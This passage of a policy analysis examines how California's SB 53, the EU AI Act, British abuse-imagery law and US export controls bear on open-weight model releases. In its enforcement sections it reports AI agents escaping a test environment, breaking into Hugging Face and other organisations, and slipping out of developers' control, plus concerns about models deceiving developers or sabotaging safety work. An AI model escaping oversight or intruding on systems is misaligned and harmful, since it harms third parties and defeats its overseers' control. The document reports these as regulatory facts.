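The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned a closed model. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

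OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there was no known public action on the complaint by late November.

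A week later, in Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme. His office had already sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images that its Grok chatbot had produced. xAI publishes weights for some older models, but the letter did not concern the release of weights or catastrophic risk.

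The most serious case began in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. However, the law's deception category does not require actual harm. KQED also says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but that exclusion is part of the deception category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so there is at least an argument that the exclusion did not apply. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some incident categories to events that cause actual harm.

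Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), refers to the industry's compliance with California law in general and names two new laws, on chatbots and toys for children, that his department is ready to enforce. It does not mention SB 53. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, which sells access to closed models.

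On 16 November the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

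IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims, neither of them based on SB 53, although a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the claim of unlawful conduct. The state wants injunctions, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. SB 53 allows far larger penalties per violation, but an injunction, unlike a fine, could directly change how OpenAI tests its models. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson objects that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

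None of these cases concerns the publication of weights. In the largest, the best-known host of open models was the victim. There was also no known SB 53 complaint against Meta or Nvidia, both of which have published the weights of large models. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on incidents starting on 1 January 2027, but the figures will be anonymised and combined, so they may not show whether any incident involved an open model.

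In California, the nuisance claim is probably a greater legal risk to open developers than SB 53. If a court accepts that careless testing of a powerful model can be a public nuisance, a later Attorney General could try the same argument against a company that publishes such a model knowing that users can remove its safeguards. The argument would face obstacles, including the unsettled question of whether weights count as speech. It would rest on a general law that predates modern AI, so its success would not depend on SB 53.

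### Whether the duties weigh more on open releases

Although SB 53 blocks nothing, critics can still argue that it burdens open developers more than closed ones, partly because of the risk assessment. A closed developer can assess its model with the filters and monitoring that customers will encounter. An honest assessment of open weights has to consider what happens after someone fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals, which takes more work and will often produce a more alarming result. The company must then publish a summary of that result, and anyone who later sues over a harm can quote from it.

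The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests a second problem, which is that ambiguous wording in a framework is riskier for an open developer. If a regulator had decided that OpenAI misread its own framework, OpenAI could still have corrected the hosted model. An open developer cannot correct copies it has already published, so it has to interpret the framework correctly before release.

Illinois' audits could add to this. An auditor of a closed service can inspect account closures, blocked requests and monitoring logs, but an open developer has no such records for copies that others run. If the audit rules assume that every developer has these records, an open developer would look deficient for lacking records it cannot have. A developer that gives its model away also has no subscription income from that model to pay the auditor.

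There are good replies to most of this. The companies with the heavier duties have revenue above $500 million, and a training run of this size costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so the price of a report is unlikely to decide whether they publish a model. They also write their own frameworks, so an open developer can promise thorough testing before release without promising to monitor users afterwards. An auditor checking the company against that framework would then have no reason to ask for logs. In Nolan's article, Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law's minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. SB 53 also protects statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so an assessment is not a violation just because it turns out to be wrong.

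The extra work of testing a model with its safeguards removed is harder to dismiss, but it follows from the risk. If a model can help someone build a weapon once its refusals are gone, people deciding whether to welcome the release would want to know. It seems fair to ask a large company to test for this and publish a summary, even if its closed competitor has less testing to do. It is less clear whether the worry about audits is justified, because that depends on what Illinois' auditors ask for in 2028.

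Critics have a better argument about where these laws may lead. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last, and expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing its deployment. Brookings presents the law as a way to gather evidence for future regulation. California's legislature found that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be needed. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It must consider the open-source community's views, but a lower compute threshold would cover many open developers who are now exempt.

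CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents. The research itself restricts no one, but if California later required developers to switch off every copy of a model, no developer of open-weight models could comply.

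## The EU AI Act and its open-source exemption

Unlike SB 53, the EU AI Act gives officials the power to take a model off the market. It also exempts open-source developers from some of the duties that closed developers owe, unless their model is powerful enough to count as a systemic-risk model.

### What the exemption removes

Article 53 places four duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, but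 they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

| Duty | Open-source licence | Restrictive licence | Systemic-risk model, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Applies | Applies |
| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt | Applies | Applies |
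| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Exempt | Applies | Applies |
| Safety duties in Article 55 | None | None | Applies |

The Act's preamble explains this split. People can examine a published model themselves, so official documentation adds less. But weights reveal very little about training data, so a novelist who suspects that a developer copied her books would learn almost nothing by downloading the model.

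Small open developers seem able to write the training summary. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five published summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and gave four of them a passing grade. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any. The sample is biased towards good summaries because these developers chose to publish, but an AI Office official similarly said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

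The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models because it is based on transparency, which does not make a dangerous capability safer. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, publishing its architecture does not reduce that risk. Under the preamble, an open licence is therefore not enough to exempt a systemic-risk model from the rules.

A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold can still argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. The Commission also relies on providers to report how much compute they used. The open letter that Uuk describes calls on the EU to build the capacity to check these reports, which would help with a model like Kimi K3, whose training compute is unknown.

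### Which licences qualify, and who answers for a modified model

In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission explained how it interprets the exemption. The licence must let people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The MIT licence on DeepSeek's R1 and the Apache licence on gpt-oss-120b both give these freedoms.

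Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify for the exemption if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, or if it makes very large users ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licence does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A licence that excludes EU users would presumably fail too. The developer may require credit, and may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate. The developer cannot charge for the model but may sell optional services with it.

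A developer whose licence does not count as "open source" under the Commission's strict reading has to write the documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative, but it may still publish the weights. That reading is therefore a much smaller problem for open developers than the systemic-risk rules.

Someone who modifies a published model can also become a provider. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, trained with an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a third would be about 1.6 × 10^24. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would be about 1.3 × 10^25, more than enough to train a systemic-risk model from scratch. If the modifier cannot find or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk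 model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

Hardly any hobbyists or start-ups will reach these amounts. Someone who reaches them by modifying an ordinary model has to document only the changes, but someone who reaches them by modifying a systemic-risk model has to meet all the safety duties.

This is generous to the open-source community, but it leaves the original developer having to anticipate what strangers will do to its model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of its original training compute, so the person who does it will almost never become a provider under the rule of thumb, and the original developer remains the only company with safety duties.

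### Safety duties once the weights are public

A company that wants to publish a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the higher of the two estimates for Kimi K3, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Pinsent Masons notes that developers should know before training ends that they will cross it, because they plan their use of compute in advance. According to the preamble, early notice is especially important for models that developers intend to release as open source, since compliance measures may be harder to apply after release. The legislators evidently expected some developers to publish systemic-risk models and did not forbid it.

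The company must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It can do nearly all of this before release, and the preamble calls for evaluation particularly before a model first reaches the market. In ECO, Virkkunen describes testing by outside experts as an obligation for very capable models, but the Act also allows internal testing. The firmer expectation of outside testing comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to demonstrate compliance. An open developer can meet that expectation as easily as a closed one, and perhaps more easily, because it need not worry about outside testers leaking weights it is about to publish.

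The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is harder to meet because it covers risks from the model's use as well as its development, and the company can't control how the model is used once the weights are public. Before release, the company can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, test how easily fine-tuning undoes those refusals, and offer the model as a hosted service for a few months. After release, it can publish warnings and improved versions.

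If the company finds that the model would be too dangerous without the monitoring and filters of a hosted service, the only way to comply may be to keep the weights private. Signatories to the Code explicitly commit to go ahead only when they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act would then stop an open release while allowing a closed release of the same model. Critics can fairly call that a restriction on open weights, though the developer makes the first judgement, and the restriction would apply only to models it found too dangerous to give away. Virkkunen took a similar view of models in general, saying in an interview with the German news agency dpa that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

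The company must also track, document and report serious incidents. This requires knowing what has happened, not controlling it, and a closed developer has an advantage because it can search its own logs. Under the Code, an open developer can rely on press reports, research papers, incident databases and reports from businesses that use the model. It will miss some incidents, but so do closed developers. Virkkunen complained in November that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

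Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on. Before publication, this means protecting the weights against theft. The Code ends the security commitment once a model's weights are available for public download, since theft is then no longer a risk. It also exempts any model less capable than one that is publicly downloadable. A strong open release can therefore relax the security commitments of closed competitors, which critics say the law favours.

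Open developers therefore face few special difficulties with the evaluation and security requirements, and some with incident reporting. The risk mitigation requirement could prevent a release, but only when the safeguards that still work once the weights are public are not enough. As of late November 2026, no developer is known to have concluded under the Act that such safeguards were not enough.

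### What the Commission could do to a published model

In its guidance for companies, the European Commission calls its informal talks with providers, known as technical compliance dialogues, "a first tool of choice". The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office may turn to formal powers when these talks do not resolve its concerns. Those powers include information requests (Article 91), evaluations (Article 92) and measures as severe as a recall (Article 93).

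The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. A laboratory with turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it, while a company with turnover above €500 million could be fined at most 3%. The rule is therefore harsher on small developers, including many open ones, although the Commission has to keep each fine proportionate. Fines would be harder to collect from a developer with no staff, property or customers in the EU.

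Lawyers disagree about when the Commission can use these powers, and the timing is particularly important for open weights. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers use this exclusion to argue that the Commission cannot act on incidents during testing. If they are right, the Commission might be unable to order changes to an open-weight model until the developer published it, by which time other people would have copies. Arab48 reports Virkkunen's contrary view that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The duty to notify the Commission before release supports her view, since early notice would be of limited use if the Commission could not act until release. No court has decided the question.

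The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than models, but the definitions help show what an order could achieve after a model's weights are published. A *withdrawal* is meant to stop a product in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. A *recall* is meant to get it back from users, take it out of service or disable it. A developer that has published weights can carry out much of a withdrawal by deleting the files from its own pages, closing any hosted version and ending its updates, but for a recall it can only ask people to delete their copies. Article 93 requests go to the provider, so hosting sites and other people with copies would not automatically have to do anything.

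A withdrawal could still change what businesses do. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, mentions a leading German technology company that said it was leaving the French developer Mistral for open Chinese models. A company like that, with customers and lawyers, would probably hesitate to keep relying on a model that the Commission had ordered off the market. Someone who wanted the model for a cyberattack would keep the file, so an order would have the most effect on the users who worry regulators least. If the problem was missing paperwork, a fine would make more sense, because it would put pressure on the developer without taking the model away from law-abiding users.

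### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler dates the first information requests to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date fits better, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. Mondaq may have taken its date from the weekend when Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn.

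Accounts also differ on what the Commission asked. Mondaq reports that it sent safety questions to an undisclosed number of developers, and separate questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies. Arab48 gives the figure of more than 30 for a review of safety and security measures. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that the requests went to more than 30 companies in two main areas. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives his two subjects as copyright and the safety and security of models.

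The figure is therefore best read as the total. Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models, and lists security first among the three topics of those requests. So the safety questions probably went to a smaller group, and many of the other companies were probably asked only about copyright and training data. The Commission has not published a breakdown, and some companies may have received both sets of questions.

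In her October interview with dpa, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests, but she did not name the Chinese firms or reveal which questions they had to answer. The Commission had at first withheld all names, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) could report only that the companies were located around the world. Since many leading Chinese developers publish weights, the Commission has probably questioned at least one open-weight developer. DeepSeek is an obvious candidate, and Fortune (2026) had named it in July among the companies that the AI Office would monitor, but nobody has confirmed that it received a request.

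According to the reports, the Commission did not challenge the publication of weights in either set of questions. The copyright questions concerned duties that open and closed developers share. One safety question, about how companies monitor their models on the market, would be harder for an open developer to answer. The developer would have to explain that it cannot see most copies and describe what it does instead. The Commission's response to such answers will be better evidence of its attitude toward open weights than the questions are. If it rejected every such answer, it would in effect be demanding that systemic-risk models stay closed.

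Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* that by 9 November all the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. As of late November, there was no publicly known evaluation under Article 92, measure under Article 93 or fine against a general-purpose model provider.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the open developers

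The companies that received the most attention sell access to closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before the news became public, according to officials in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. Both then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin reports, citing Euronews. On 6 November it sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

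Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an investigation. It is one in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Commission does not seem to have taken a more formal step, and in November Virkkunen was still saying that investigations might follow.

No open-weight developer is known to have received a comparable second round of questions. But OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their agents broke into other organisations, and no similar incident has been traced to a developer's open-weight release, so the difference does not show that the Commission is lenient towards open models. A fair comparison would need an open model and a closed one involved in similar harm. The record so far shows only that the Commission has concentrated on companies with serious incidents, and that those companies happen to be closed.

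Limited staff may also explain the choice. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. In the same article, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI urged the office to focus on the few providers of the most capable models. If it followed her advice, it would leave most open developers alone but have good reason to look closely at a model like Kimi K3.

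### Tests of Chinese open-weight models

The European Commission's scientific service (the Joint Research Centre) and the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) have both tested Chinese open-weight models, according to LB.ua, which cites Politico. Commission spokesperson Maciej Berestecki described the Centre's work as a comparative scientific study that also covers leading American and European models. The Centre runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and has not negotiated special access with their developers. It is also looking at possible scientific uses for them.

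This research differs from an evaluation under Article 92, in which the AI Office examines a particular provider's compliance and can demand access and fine a provider that refuses. The Centre didn't need that power because anyone can download the models. Closed models have been harder to examine. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to gain access to some of them, including Anthropic's Mythos.

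The research could still have legal consequences. Pinsent Masons reports that the Centre has also been studying how the EU should classify general-purpose models. If the tests showed that a Chinese open model had dangerous abilities despite modest training compute, the results might help justify designating it as a systemic-risk model. The developer would then lose the open-source exemption and have to meet the Article 55 duties for a model people had already downloaded.

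## Laws on abusive imagery, and the sites that host models

A new British law makes it a crime to have a copy of a model that was made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse imagery. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act makes it a crime to have a model's weights, and nothing in the frontier-AI laws restricts published model files as clearly. The British law does not appear to have come into force yet. So far, one website's decision to block British users has cut off their access to far more models than any known prosecution has.

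### The British offence

British law already punished people who made, possessed or shared AI-generated abuse images, but not people who shared the models that produce them. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says offenders were training off-the-shelf models on abuse imagery, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks this material, found a page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, and the percentage rise in the factsheet implies it identified about 13 the year before.

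Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in facilitating their creation. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so the definition covers a full set of weights and the small add-on files people use to change what a larger model produces. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone had generated an image.

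The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and anyone sentenced to 12 months or more is subject to the notification rules for sex offenders. If a company commits the offence, a director who consented to it is guilty too. The law also applies to British citizens and companies acting abroad, so a British firm could not avoid it by moving its servers overseas.

The accused has a defence if they can prove either that they received the file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they possessed or supplied it without knowing or having cause to suspect what it was. The Act also protects the intelligence agencies, staff of Ofcom (the communications regulator), and people working to prevent or investigate crime.

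The difficult cases will probably involve models that also have a lawful use. Many image models on hosting sites are tuned for adult pornography, and some of them can also produce illegal images of children. The phrase "made or adapted for use" most naturally refers to what the maker built the model for, so a model would not be illegal just because it can produce such images. But the Act does not expressly require proof of the maker's intention, and a prosecutor might argue that a publisher who knew why people wanted a model had adapted it for that use. The government promises in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the Act contains no exemption for them, so a court would have to reach that result from the Act's wording.

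### Whether anyone can be charged yet

Only part of the Act took effect on 29 June 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. Under section 255, the Home Secretary or another Secretary of State chooses when the model-file offence starts in England and Wales. In August 2026 the official text still marked the offence as not in force, and no later regulations starting it are known. Part 5 creates parallel offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland, where the devolved authorities choose the start date. The Scottish version is slightly narrower because it leaves out images that don't look like photographs.

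Nobody can be charged with the offence until it comes into force. There are no known charges over a model file under any other law, but this is weak evidence that none have been brought, because reports of abuse-image trials seldom describe the software that police found.

The first case over a published model might instead involve fake nude images of adults. A separate set of offences covers the tools that make them, and DWF lists provisions on these tools as already in force. The Home Office issued guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that a downloadable model was such a tool.

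### Permission to test

It is a crime for a developer to produce an abuse image, even to test whether its model can. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that developers therefore cannot tell when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked.

The Act therefore lets the government authorise organisations to run these tests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers, and says the tests can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The defence depends on further regulations, and the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says Parliament is to approve a draft of them first.

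Permission to test matters more to open developers, who cannot fix the copies they have already published. If the government authorises only large companies and charities, a small open developer will have no lawful way to run the most relevant test before publishing. The regulations could prevent this by letting an authorised charity test models on behalf of others.

### The European ban

The EU's ban also covers intimate images of adults, but it regulates the supply and use of AI systems, so keeping a file is not in itself an offence. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Commission had not proposed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces it to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and to the European Parliament, which proposed its own version. The Council adopted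 its position in March 2026, two months after people caused an international scandal by using xAI's Grok chatbot to undress people in photographs.

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes three prohibited acts. A company may not put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It also may not put a system on the market without reasonable safety measures against such use. Anyone deploying a system is barred from using it for that purpose. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that national market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. That is more than twice the maximum for breaching the Act's general-purpose model duties.

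The ban applies from 2 December 2026, so it has no enforcement record yet. It is unclear whether it covers model weights alone, because it concerns AI *systems*, which the Act distinguishes from models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the article on the Act's scope still lists the two separately. According to the Act's original preamble, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

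On that reading, a developer who uploads only weights has not put a system on the market, but one who packages them in a desktop program with a text box has. A website that runs the model for visitors also provides a system. An open-source licence would not help in either case, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems excludes prohibited practices. But an authority might argue that weights published with ready-made code to run them amount to a system. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft when the ban took effect, so this distinction could change.

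If the ban applies to a published model, the requirement for safety measures will be a bigger problem for open developers than the prohibition on purpose-built tools. Kitson gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. Both are easiest for a company that runs the model itself, so a crucial question for open image models is whether built-in safeguards count if users can remove them.

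This ban is part of the AI Act, so an order under it against an open-weight image model would count as a restrictive order under an AI safety statute. However, officials might be objecting only to the images and not to the publication of the weights.

### What a hosting site has to do

The British offence covers supplying a model, which hosting sites do. The Act protects a site if a user uploaded the file, the site's operator did not know what it was, and the operator removes it promptly on finding out. This protection does not cover files uploaded by people acting under the operator's authority or control. The rule is stricter for individual users, who lose the usual defence if they merely had *cause to suspect* what a file was.

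A host may find it difficult to tell what a model file does. Moderators can recognise an illegal picture by looking at it, but they can't judge a model that way, and testing it by generating images could be a crime unless the government has authorised the host as a tester. The host will probably rely on the file's name, its description, sample pictures and complaints. A cautious host may therefore remove some lawful models, while an abusive model with an innocent name could stay up.

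Another new offence covers people who run or moderate an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. It carries up to ten years in prison, twice the maximum for the model-file offence, but it was also not yet in force by August 2026. A site that exists to trade in abusive models would be an obvious target, but a general host that unknowingly stores one would not, because it lacks that intention.

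In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal material it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. American law shields websites from most civil claims over what their users post, but not from federal criminal law. Neither requires a host to get permission before letting a user publish model weights.

Britain's Online Safety Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) explains that the Act covers search engines and "user-to-user services", where people encounter material that others have posted. A site where users share models and the pictures they make with them fits that description, so it must assess the risk of illegal material and, if it carries pornography, prevent children from seeing it. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home is not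 providing such a service, so the Act leaves that private use to the criminal law.

### Civitai's decision to leave Britain

Civitai, an American site where users share image models and the pictures they make with them, blocked British visitors at the end of 24 July 2025. The Online Safety Act's duties to protect children, including strong age checks for pornography, took effect the next day. Civitai blamed the Act, saying a company of its size could not bear the cost and legal risk of the rules as a whole, including risk assessments, moderation and age checks. The maximum fine under the Act is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

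Civitai chose to block British users itself. No one had ordered it to, and Ofcom is not known to have acted against the company beforehand. But the law very probably caused the block, and the evidence for this chilling effect is about as strong as such evidence gets. The law applied to the site, the timing fits, Civitai cited the law when it acted, and people in other countries could still use the site. The block also cut British users off from every model on the site, including those that had nothing to do with pornography.

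The Civitai case is much weaker evidence about AI safety laws. The Online Safety Act regulates websites, and a site with the same pornographic pictures and no models would have faced the same age-check duty. Hugging Face, which hosts far more models, stayed open to British users. The large language models that frontier-AI laws address were never Civitai's main business.

Ofcom's best-known AI case also concerned a service. The Independent's *What to know about UK legal changes* describes Ofcom's January 2026 investigation of X over the Grok images. xAI responded by restricting what Grok would do with photographs of real people.

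Two months before the British block, Civitai had banned models of real people worldwide. It said it had to do so to continue talks with payment companies, though it also cited tightening laws on such images. Its card processor stopped serving it that month anyway, over its sexual content. A payment company can drop a lawful business, which then has no regulator's decision to appeal. The processor may have feared lawsuits or bad publicity, but repealing the Online Safety Act would not have restored Civitai's card payments. The ban therefore belongs in a different category from the British block, though both made models harder to get.

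### The disappearance of Stable Diffusion 1.5

In late August 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the world's most widely used open image models, from its original page on Hugging Face. It also removed its other models from the site. Runway did not publicly explain why, and no authority is known to have ordered the removal.

Concern about abuse imagery is a plausible reason for the removal. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train the model. They recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. But Runway did not act until eight months after that report, and there are other possible explanations. Earlier in August 2024, a judge had allowed artists' copyright claims against Runway and other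 companies to proceed. Runway had also moved on to selling its own closed video models. It removed everything on its page, which is at least as consistent with a general cleanup as with concern about one model.

A frontier-AI law is the least likely cause of the removal. California's legislature passed SB 1047 the same week, but the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it, and it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Stable Diffusion cost a tiny fraction of that. Other users soon put a copy back on Hugging Face, so the removal mainly broke software that relied on the original address.

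### General-purpose models

One view is that these laws hardly matter for general-purpose models. The British offence depends on what someone made or adapted a file to do, and a language model that writes code and summarises documents falls well outside it. Legislators have outlawed a particular criminal tool, as they outlaw the images it makes. Someone can support that ban and still want every general-purpose model to be free to download.

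The other answer is that Parliament has accepted that a model file can be harmful enough to make merely having a copy a crime. A later law could use the same wording for models adapted to design biological weapons. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* notes that the EU's ban already extends beyond dedicated "nudifier" apps, so a system that nobody designed for abuse can be illegal because its safeguards are inadequate.

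The first answer is more convincing for the British offence, because Parliament would have to debate and pass a new Act to extend it to other uses. The second is persuasive for the EU ban. If authorities decide that a safeguard is unreasonable whenever a user can remove it, very few open image models could comply, and the ban would in practice favour hosted services. If they instead accept careful filtering of training data and testing before release as reasonable, open developers will have a workable way to comply.

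## Export controls, procurement bans and privacy orders against AI models

Officials have used export, procurement and privacy laws against AI models more forcefully than they have used any AI safety statute. In most cases they restricted a company's service or the use of a model on government computers, and they rarely restricted the model files that anyone can download.

### The 2025 rule that exempted published weights

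The AI Diffusion Rule is the closest the United States has come to a general control on model weights, and it exempted open ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued the rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could often export such weights without applying for a licence.

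BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the control as covering "certain advanced closed-weight" models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the rule does not inhibit the publication of open weights "in any way". Under the rule, data centres abroad that wanted easier access to American chips had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how quickly data could leave them. Taken literally, those conditions might have stopped a company from publishing a model it stored there, so BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) exempts the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

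Open releases would also have loosened the control on closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that a closed model less powerful than the best open one needed no licence, even above 10^26 FLOP. On the estimates given earlier, open models trail the best closed ones by four months to a year, so many closed models would have stopped needing a licence within about a year.

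BIS exempted open weights because it judged that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. That reasoning left room for a later administration to decide differently. NTIA, the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, had taken a similar position in July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to collect evidence about their risks, compare it with set thresholds, and act if the risks became large enough. Both judgements predate DeepSeek's R1, so they do not show what officials would decide about a 2026 model.

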